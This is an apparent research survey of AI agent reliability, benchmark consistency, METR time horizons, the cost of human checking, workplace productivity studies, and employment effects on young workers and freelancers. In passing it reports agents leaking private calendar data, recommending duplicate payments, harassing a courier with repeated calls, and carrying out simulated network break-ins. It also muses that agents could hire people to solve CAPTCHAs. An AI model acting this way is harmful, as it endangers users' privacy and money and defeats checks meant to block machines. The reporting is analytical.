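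The older GPT-5.4 had a higher average than Astra on the same tasks, at 65.4%, but it passed only 128 of them every time. A firm choosing by average score would have picked the less dependable model. Kimi K3, an even more extreme case, passed 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its estimated rate of passing all 20 was 17.6%. A firm that can recognise a good result cheaply might do very well with Kimi K3, because it could run the model several times and keep the best attempt. Other firms would be much better off with Astra.

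Two smaller tests show a similar pattern. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which used 50 tasks in ordinary computer programs, Astra passed 87.2% of single attempts and 88.0% of tasks at least once in five attempts, so retries added almost nothing. On one group of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), Astra passed 17 on all three attempts and 20 at least once, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14 on all three and 21 at least once. The two models differ by only a few tasks, but the results fit the *Thinkingbox* finding that newer models can become more consistent without solving a wider range of problems.

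When an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, a firm that does the same work every day can test the agent on each task many times, hand over the ones that always succeed and keep people on the rest. A firm whose projects are all different gains less from knowing that Astra always succeeds on half of some collection of tasks, because its next project may belong to either half. Such a firm depends on the agent to predict when it is likely to fail.

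### How much the grading matters

A run must meet every criterion to pass *ShellBench*, so some failures are minor. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed because they didn't name the files that supported the choice, which the user had asked for. That omission would matter to an auditor but might not matter to someone planning dinner.

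GPT-6.1 Sol, the AI model that succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When human annotators reviewed a sample of its decisions on individual criteria, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Koc and colleagues also had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six of them received both a pass and a fail. Some of the mixed results are therefore due to inconsistent grading rather than differences in the agent's work.

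More worryingly, 9.9% of the 26,151 runs that met every criterion for correctness failed a safety criterion, for example by revealing a private calendar entry in a reply. On a task about freight bills, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Some safety failures were milder, such as not mentioning a child's school pickup when the rubric required a plan for it. Someone who checked only whether an agent had finished the job would still have missed all of these failures.

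The choice of harness made little difference to average scores on *ShellBench*, unlike on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Averaged over the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses, scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. The *ShellBench* harnesses are all finished products, so probably none had a handicap as severe as discarding a model's reasoning after each move. The choice could still matter for an individual model. Astra scored 65.3% in its best harness and 55.4% in its worst.

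### Failures on easy questions

Difficulty doesn't explain all the failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the test can detect when a model answers one variant correctly but fails another.

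The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Over four attempts, they solved every family of question variants at least once. But on average they were consistently right across attempts and variants in only 85.8% of families, and the best model in 92.4%. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with image questions than with text.

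The researchers started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly, and they preferred failures that people would find absurd, so these numbers don't estimate how often a model fails on easy questions in general. Also, the fact that most people can count the mugs doesn't mean that one person would count them correctly every time. Google says in its launch post, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, that frontier models had made significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

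Even so, the results make it harder to assume, as people often do of each other, that a model that can do the difficult part of a job will get the easy part right. With current models, it would be a mistake for a manager who sees an agent prove a theorem to stop checking whether it has counted the boxes in a photograph correctly.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. Models attempt the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

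A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours is therefore expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a week. This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for a week. It might finish, or fail, such a task in an afternoon.

The choice of success rate matters a great deal. If an agent had the same chance of an irreparable mistake in every hour's worth of work, its success rate on a task of length *t* would be

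0.5^(*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be about a third as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. Real curves can be flatter. Where tasks are hard for reasons other than length, as they seem to be on the Remote Labor Index, a model may fail a fair share of short tasks too, and the gap between the two horizons becomes even larger.

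METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) gives the main result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

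When a model passes nearly all the tasks in a test, there are few failures to show at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. A small change in the method, or a couple of flawed tasks, can then move the model's time horizon by many hours. METR needs longer tasks to fix this, but paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one is expensive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the originals, and using estimated lengths adds another source of error. The trend is probably more reliable than the exact figure of a week, since an error that affects all models equally would move the line without changing its slope.

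Most of this progress is on work that a computer can check. The models did much worse when METR gave them tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in actual jobs. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than a test. He reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam's data are more relevant to firms than test results, but employees choose what to delegate, and they probably hand over harder tasks as the models improve. Success rates could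 then rise slowly even if the models were improving quickly. Naam and METR may both be right about the kind of work they measured.

### When delegation saves money

An unreliable agent can still be worth using if a person checks its work. The break-even price for projects on the Remote Labor Index, *c*/*p* for an agent that costs *c* per attempt and succeeds at a rate *p*, left out the cost of that checking. Let *k* be the cost of checking and *H* the price of having a person do the job. If the person redoes everything that fails, the agent saves money only when

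*c* + *k* < *pH*

At Claude Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, the agent saves a firm an average of about $95 per $600 project, before the cost of the attempt. If each attempt uses the full $150 budget, the firm loses about $55 per project even when checking is free. But $150 was a cap, so the agent may often have cost less. If an attempt cost $50, the firm would have about $45 left to spend on checking. At Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, the average saving rises to about $248, and even a $150 attempt leaves nearly $100 for checking.

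The rule assigns no value to a failed attempt, but a failed attempt often has some. A half-finished design may save an hour or two for the person who takes over, in which case the agent is worth using at a lower success rate. A draft with a hidden fault can raise the success rate needed, if finding the fault takes longer than starting again.

For everyday tasks, people's time matters more than the price of the model. An attempt at a *ShellBench* task cost an estimated $1.10 with Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and their success rates were almost the same. Five minutes of checking by somebody who earns $30 an hour costs $2.50. A firm that still has to check every result therefore saves little by using a cheaper model, and will see large savings only when it can stop checking.

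The success rate at which a firm can stop checking is usually much higher than the rate at which the agent becomes worth using. Suppose an error that nobody catches costs the firm *L*, including the cost of putting it right. Assuming a check would catch every error, the firm should drop the check only when

(1 − *p*)(*L* − *H*) < *k*

Suppose the agent costs $50, checking its work costs $30, a person would charge $600, and an uncaught error costs $5,000. Using the agent with checks is worthwhile once it succeeds 13% of the time. Skipping the checks is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 99.3% of the time. Between those figures, the agent is useful but needs supervision. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about coding assistants, which became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

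Showing that an agent has passed the higher threshold also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident of a success rate above 99.3%, a firm would need about 440 comparable successes in a row. After twenty in a row, it could be equally confident only that the rate is above 86%. A firm that processes a thousand invoices a day can collect 440 results within a day, while one that designs three buildings a year would need more than a century. A firm may also have to repeat the test whenever its supplier replaces the model.

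### Checking capacity as a limit

If people have to check the work agents do, their time limits how much of it is useful. Someone who needs 15 minutes to check a report can approve at most 32 in an eight-hour day, however many the agents write. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that across the whole economy, once machines can produce almost unlimited work, the value they create depends on how much of it people can verify.

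This describes today's office work fairly well, but how much the limit matters depends on the kind of work. A program can check a mathematical proof, and automated tests can catch many errors in software, so people in those fields can accept far more output than they could read. A firm can also check only a random tenth of its invoices if an occasional error costs little. Raising an agent's success rate from 60% to 95% also spares people a lot of repairs, but somebody still has to look at every result to find the 5% that are wrong.

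Using AI to check AI would remove the limit if it worked, and it already works for some purposes. But the judge on *ShellBench* sometimes gave different verdicts on identical work, and the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed two to three times as much work from newer models as people did. Until judges improve, firms that rely on them may still need people to check the work, even if they don't realize it.

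### Two out of three

Narayanan's claim that an agent can currently have only two of three properties follows fairly naturally from these thresholds. The three are being general-purpose, being automated and being suitable for high-stakes work. A general-purpose agent can do high-stakes work if a person checks it, as when a lawyer reviews a draft contract. It can be automated if little depends on the result, such as a list of films to watch. An automated agent can be trusted with people's lives if engineers built it for a single job, as they did with driverless taxis.

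The *ShellBench* results mostly support him. Astra failed a safety criterion in 9.4% of runs, the lowest rate of any model, and the tasks were ordinary errands. Even if half of those failures were harmless omissions, few firms would let a system like that move money without approval.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful break-ins are a partial exception, since a general-purpose model worked alone for hours on something that would have been very serious outside a simulation. But an attacker loses little from a failed attempt, while the network's defender would need to succeed every time, which is the situation Narayanan has in mind. His rule may therefore protect less against misuse than against firms automating too early.

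The claim is also vague about what counts as general-purpose. Narayanan calls an agent general-purpose if people can instruct it to do different tasks, unlike software built for a single task. Suppose a firm lets Astra run only the workflows it has passed hundreds of times. The model is as general as before, but the firm is using it for a fixed list of tasks, much like ordinary software. If this counts as general-purpose, some firms may soon have all three properties in a limited area. If it doesn't, the claim is easier to defend but a weaker guide to the effect on jobs, because firms could still automate a great deal of work by approving a single model for one workflow after another.

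Recent progress makes this route more plausible than it was when Narayanan spoke in July. Astra had a lower average than GPT-5.4 on *Thinkingbox* but was far more consistent, so reliability can improve quickly even when accuracy doesn't. High-volume work with clear results will probably reach the threshold first. Rare decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor, are much further away because nobody can run them hundreds of times. Firms trust human managers with such decisions on far less evidence, but a manager has a career to lose, and a good one knows when to ask for help. The agents in the Princeton study had not clearly become better at knowing this on open-ended tasks.

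## Experiments and measurements in workplaces

Employees choose which tasks to give an agent, check some of the results and change their habits as they learn what it does well. Researchers study this through randomised trials, where chance decides when people may use AI, and by observing ordinary use. Trials make it easier to identify the effects of AI. Observation covers many more workers and months, but early adopters may already have differed from other workers.

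### METR's trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in code they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to save time, but tasks took them 19% longer with it, as Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) recount in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%.

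That result describes tools that are now well over a year old. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

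Holding back a few tasks like that can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI saves 5% of the time on the ten small tasks but about 48% on all eleven, cutting the total from 40 hours to 21.

METR therefore thinks the raw figures probably understate the speedup. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people further. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR's reasoning is sensible, but it relies partly on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

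Neither trial provides much evidence about autonomy. METR timed developers and their tools together, so its measurements don't distinguish a developer who corrects an agent every two minutes from one who leaves it alone for an hour, if both take the same time to finish. Programmers' reluctance to work without AI shows how much they have come to rely on it, but not whether AI could do the work alone. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. It could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, although that would deter even more of the people who refuse to give it up.

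### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

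Active developers' average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline, but only in the tenth month. The announcement itself had very little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

The figure of 2.09 includes everything else that raised output at the company over the same period. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, given the amount of use developers had reached by April 2026. This estimate is uncertain because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly result from high output. Averaged over all the months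 after adoption, the gain ranges from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

A public target also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but they don't seem to have done so, since the median request grew from 35 lines to 61. The longer requests didn't necessarily accomplish more, because AI may write more lines for the same job. Developers were active on only about one more day a month.

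The AI was cheap, at about $19 per pull request in April 2026, even though spending on Claude Code, the main coding agent, had risen about 20-fold since the previous July to $856 per developer. Colleagues' attention was much scarcer, as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
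|---|---|---|
| Any review by a human colleague | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of requests had tripled, colleagues were reviewing roughly 2.4 times as many as before, but the number that no colleague reviewed had grown about ninefold. This is the best evidence from any of these workplaces that AI's work is going unchecked by humans, and it is close to what Gwern predicted. The company stopped sending reviewers some of the work because they were slowing the process down.

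It is weaker evidence that the AI worked alone, because the developer who submitted a request may have read every line of it. The company's logs can't rule this out, since they record how much code the AI wrote and what it cost, but not how long an agent ran before somebody stepped in.

Quality did not obviously collapse. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, though the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Neither measure would reveal code that works today but nobody understands well enough to change next year. The share of requests undoing earlier changes also depends on people noticing faults, and fewer people were looking for them.

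The company was close to an ideal case, with no limits on AI spending and a lot of recent code. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories (the folders that hold a project's code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero.

### More code than software

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before anyone uses the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked those steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on tasks without supervision.

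Most developers now use some AI, so it is hard to find non-users to compare them with. Demirer and his co-authors instead matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Anything else that changed during the year could look like an effect of AI, so they tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

| Activity after adopting all three generations | Multiple of previous level |
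|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards the user. Commits rise by 180%, but releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rise by only 30%. More new apps now appear in several of the main app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces studied. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of the paper, downloads and user reviews didn't keep pace with releases either.

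Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether good ones take longer than three months to find an audience. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, such as a program that saves an accounts department a day of work each week. If Narayanan is right that teams will increasingly have software made just for them, app store data will become a worse measure of AI coding's value.

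The three generations also give a rough indication of how much autonomy contributes. Autocomplete and interactive agents together raised commits by 140%, and autonomous agents brought the increase to 180%, so autonomous agents accounted for less than a quarter of the extra commits. That share could grow quickly, because they are the newest tools and developers have had the least time to learn how to use them.

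### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan's keynote for AI as Normal Technology helps explain how developers can write much more code without releasing much more software. He divides software work into three layers. Deciding means finding out what customers need and planning what to build. Executing means writing and debugging the code. Delivering includes testing, fitting the product into customers' systems, maintaining it, and understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. He thinks AI is compressing only the executing layer, which was originally perhaps a third of the work.

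Lines and commits mostly measure execution. A merged pull request also requires a little delivery work, and a release requires much more work in all three layers. With execution at a third of the work, the bottleneck bound limits the overall gain to 50%, so a 30% rise in releases is roughly as expected. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, so extra code is a very poor substitute for people to review and release it.

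METR's slowdown fits less obviously, because its developers had chosen their tasks in advance and were mostly carrying them out. The tools were older, and the developers knew their code so well that AI had less to add. He and colleagues point out that the gains at their company were also smallest in old code. The studies also measured different things. Suppose a task takes two hours either by hand or with an agent, but the agent needs the developer's attention for only one of those hours. Timing the task would show no improvement, but a developer who uses the free hour to start another task can finish twice as many in a week.

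Percentage gains also depend on the starting point. The effects on GitHub were larger for less active developers, and going from two pull requests a month to five is a 150% increase. The engineers at the company were already submitting 21 a month, so their smaller estimated gain isn't surprising.

The company's experience casts some doubt on Narayanan's claim that AI isn't compressing delivery. Code review is part of delivery, and machines took over a good part of it within months. If automated reviewers catch most of what people used to catch, the limit on the whole process is higher than his division suggests. If they don't, the company has only postponed the work, which will come back as faults and slow repairs. AI judges were far too lenient on the Remote Labor Index, which is a reason to worry. The study of the company ended in April 2026, so it can't show what happened to the code afterwards.

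Narayanan also argues that the work of deciding and delivering may grow as coding takes less effort. For example, Luke Burton, a programmer quoted in *There's no point at which turning your brain off will work* (Luu, 2026), says he used to release a basic version and improve it later, but now has agents polish the product and explore unusual cases first. Some of the benefit of AI may therefore go into better software, which a count of releases would not measure.

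### How closely people watch their agents

Burton leaves an agent unsupervised only on low-value tasks where failure is acceptable. His team had spent months moving a large project to Bazel, a tool that assembles programs from their source code. The agents needed constant supervision because the job involved so many unstated requirements, even though the goal was clear and a computer could check whether the program built. He thought it would be many months at least before an agent could do the whole job from a one-line instruction, and that this might never work.

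A single programmer's account can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the supervision is for deciding, in Narayanan's sense of the word. Burton's agents could make the changes, but he had to choose between options that nobody had thought to specify.

Users of "always-on" agents, which run on a home computer or server and keep working while their owner sleeps, reported something similar earlier in the year. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted one enthusiast who felt withdrawal when his machine went offline for six hours. Other early users told the magazine that the agents needed frequent monitoring and intervention, especially when the stakes were higher. Salman and colleagues later tested OpenClaw, one of the best-known of these agents, on 100 requests, and it fully completed 31%. They ran each request only once and kept incomplete records of the model settings, so the figure is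 weak evidence of what OpenClaw could do with the best current model.

thezvi reports in *AI #161 Part 1* that people who have used Claude for longer go back and forth with it more and hand over full autonomy slightly less. The differences are small, and early users may have harder work to do. Still, the finding counts against the idea that people gradually stop paying attention as they become comfortable with an agent.

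At the software company, however, human review fell steeply over ten months. This may be because the engineers didn't have to deal with mistakes in the same way as someone who uses Claude for her own work. They had a target that counted merged requests, and carefully reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to the reviewer's own total. If this explanation is right, how much autonomy agents get will depend on what firms reward as well as on how good the agents are.

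Some employees now let a model write the code, assume it works, and paste any error back into the model until the error goes away. Luu is impressed by how well this worked by September 2026, but not enough to want to use the results. Luu warns that an employee who only passes messages back and forth adds nothing, and that if the method ever becomes good enough, the company can run the model in a loop without her.

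### Assistants with people behind them

Outside software, most of the evidence is about older tools. Demirer and colleagues cite studies of customer support, law, consulting and writing, and note that most research on AI and productivity has found gains of 15% to 50%, usually with autocomplete or chatbots. According to He and colleagues, less experienced workers gained the most in customer support and writing. But among the company's engineers, the gains were similar from junior to senior levels. An experiment can show that an employee works faster when a chatbot drafts answers for her to send, but not whether the chatbot could do the work without her.

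Personal assistants should be a better test, because their customers want to hand over a whole errand. They are in demand. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* reports that people downloaded Meta's assistant, Muse, more than 10 million times in just over a month. The start-up behind Instinct, a rival assistant, says that about half of those who sign up still use it at least once a week after the first month.

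AI assistants handle some errands well and others badly. In Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp*, a user of Instinct said it had spotted a tax notice in his email, asked for his login details and dealt with the notice. Another customer asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. It made bookings on three platforms and phoned the delivery man every minute until he begged the customer to stop the calls.

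Several companies use people as backup in such cases. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, relays a CNBC report on three of them: Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo. Dazzle's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, described a customer who wanted a new roof, a repaired window and a glass table top. The AI confused the two kinds of glass and started checking whether the table top would fit the window. A human worker noticed and took over. Wajo uses people to make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots.

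When Duckbill opened to the public, people handled all contact with customers and used language models to work faster, as its chief executive explained in Fast Company's *Duckbill blends AI and human intelligence for personal assistant service*. Now other companies' AI agents can send it jobs automatically, which almost reverses the original arrangement. Duckbill advertises more than 200 human operators, available around the clock at $5 per completed task, to make calls, collect parcels or queue for permits.

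Duckbill's *The Human API* argues that better models won't remove the need for this, because airlines, clinics and city offices often require a human on the phone. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but some of these barriers are institutional, and a better model still can't sign for a parcel. Faff's AI, however, was able to phone the courier. It failed to stop when it should have, which is the kind of fault better models might fix.

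At these companies, employees step in on some of the errands given to an AI assistant, so the number of errands completed overstates what the AI can do alone. A better measure would be the share completed without an employee's help, and how that share changes as the models improve. A customer whose window gets repaired may not know whether software or a person arranged it. This may matter to her because she may have told the assistant things she wouldn't have told a stranger.

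For now, the human operators are a sign that agents are unreliable, but they also make it easier for an agent to act in the physical world. An agent could pay somebody $5 to collect a parcel, and use a CAPTCHA-solving service to get past barriers meant to stop machines. On the earlier rough figures, the best agents might make a profit of about $110 on a single freelance project. An agent allowed to keep that money could pay for 22 such errands.

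## Employment records and surveys of firms

A trial can show that programmers work faster with an agent, but not whether their employers then hire fewer of them. Economists study this using payroll records, job postings and surveys of firms. These sources cover far more people than any experiment, and several now run to the summer of 2026 or later, but none of them records how closely anyone supervised the software.

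### The gap among young workers

In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by "exposure", an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could take over or speed up, and tracked employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

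Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had kept pace in the exposed jobs, it would stand at 110% of its old level instead of 89%. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

The same calculation gave 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% gap compares young people's employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it is not the share who lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by 1.9%. A young person who takes a warehouse job instead of a bookkeeping job widens the gap by lowering employment in an exposed occupation and raising it in a less exposed one. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there has been no widespread displacement.

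The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Departures from those jobs actually fell. Starting pay hardly changed either.

The best evidence that AI is involved in the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task ("automation") or works through it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, and the effect shrinks steadily with age. But automation in this sense needs very little autonomy, since it includes pasting in a paragraph and copying out the translation.

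The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which could easily be chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for part of the difference. The 19% is therefore fairly believable for offices, but it is not a reliable figure for the whole economy.

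### The rival explanation from remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists have blamed AI for a fall in the hiring of beginners that working from home caused. A new employee at home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly from colleagues. Firms hire beginners partly as an investment, and that investment is worth less if the beginners take longer to become useful.

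The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they mostly concern the same jobs. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom for both. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed remote work and AI exposure separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires between occupations two standard deviations apart. When they analyzed both together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared. Firms and regions that had offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

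In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. That timing favors explanations other than AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that linked young graduates' unemployment to remote work rather than AI.

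Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to the ADP data and got a different result. Adjusting for remote work reduced their estimate for the most exposed young workers only from 18 percentage points to 15, while adjusting for education reduced it to 9. The education result could mean that something other than AI hurt educated workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also reflect the effect of AI itself, since formal education teaches the kind of written knowledge that language models are good at.

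They also concede that exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic. Relative employment in those jobs has fallen about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak, and the first 13 points of that decline only undid the boom.

The same statistical control nearly removes the AI effect in one dataset and barely changes it in another. Lambert and Schindler infer seniority from résumés and study who gets hired, while the ADP researchers know workers' ages and count who is employed. These differences could help explain the different results. Lambert and Schindler kept their conclusion in a version posted in September 2026, after the ADP update.

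Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit them with suggesting a test of whether rising interest rates could explain the results. Controlling for interest rates left the ADP estimate almost unchanged, but the available measure comes mostly from goods-producing industries and may not suit office work. EPI's *Class of 2026* points to low hiring in general, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one.

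### No spike in graduate unemployment

If AI were shutting young people out of office work, the class of 2026 might have been the first to feel the full effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August, when it is usually highest. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to a Greek news report on the study, Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*. That is within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives for earlier summers since 2022.

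Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the rate still hadn't risen significantly over time. These graduates also didn't do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. The researchers did find some evidence of higher unemployment where remote work was more available.

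This is good evidence against a collapse in graduate employment, but it doesn't contradict the ADP result. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop still counts as employed. Even if every job lost in the 1.9% fall in young people's employment had left someone unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about two points, not much more than it usually varies between summers.

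*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that employment in occupations exposed to AI fell among young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose, so graduates may also be the wrong group to watch. The ADP data fit this fairly well, since exposure made a clearer difference in occupations with few graduates than in those with many.

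### What would separate the explanations

Some jobs are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as receptionist, bank teller and file clerk. Others, such as therapist and sales manager, can be done remotely but rank relatively low on AI exposure. Young people should be losing ground in the first group if AI is responsible, and in the second if remote work is.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, even where remote work wasn't practical. This is their best argument against the rival explanation, though online banking and digital filing were reducing some of these jobs long before ChatGPT.

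They also argue that a one-off shock should have faded by now, whereas the gap was still widening in mid-2026. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a single lasting cut in hiring can widen the gap for years. Suppose a firm employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, hires 25 new 22-year-olds a year, and nobody leaves the group except by getting older. If the firm cuts hiring to 20 a year and keeps it there, the group shrinks by five a year for four years, to 80. A cut like this around the end of 2022 would therefore widen the gap until about the end of 2026.

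Data from the next two years should be more informative. If the cause was a single change in how offices work, the gap should level off. If the cause is improving AI, hiring rates for exposed jobs should keep falling, and fall faster as agents can finish more of the work. Lambert and Schindler's explanation also implies that firms that bring staff back to the office should start hiring beginners again.

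Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would be more direct, but adopters may already have been growing faster or cutting costs. Remote work and AI may also act together. Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate, written-down tasks, which made them easier to automate. If so, a strong effect of remote work in the data could partly be an effect of AI.

### Freelance markets

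Freelance markets show more clearly when tools displace work, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. No notice period or severance pay delays the effect.

Several of the figures come from businesses with a stake in them, and some are reported second-hand. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, collects numbers from the freelance platforms Upwork and Fiverr and from Vollna, a company that analyses Upwork postings. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Upwork (2026) publishes its own annual index.

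| Change | Who produced the figure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the most exposed categories fell about 7% after ChatGPT | Siddiq and Zhang | The end of the pandemic boom in online work |
| Entry-level postings fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026 | Vollna | Clients leaving the site, or labelling jobs differently |
| Active buyers fell 21.9% in a year, while clients completing projects over $1,000 rose 13% | Fiverr | A deliberate move towards larger customers |
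| Generative AI and creative contracts rose 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13% | Upwork | Smaller jobs, or more beginners competing for them |

Postings across the whole site fell by 19.1% over the same period, so about two-thirds of the decline in entry-level postings would have happened if they had just followed the market. The rest is a shift away from beginners. It continues an earlier shift, when entry-level jobs fell from nearly 15% of postings in 2024 to under 9% in 2025.

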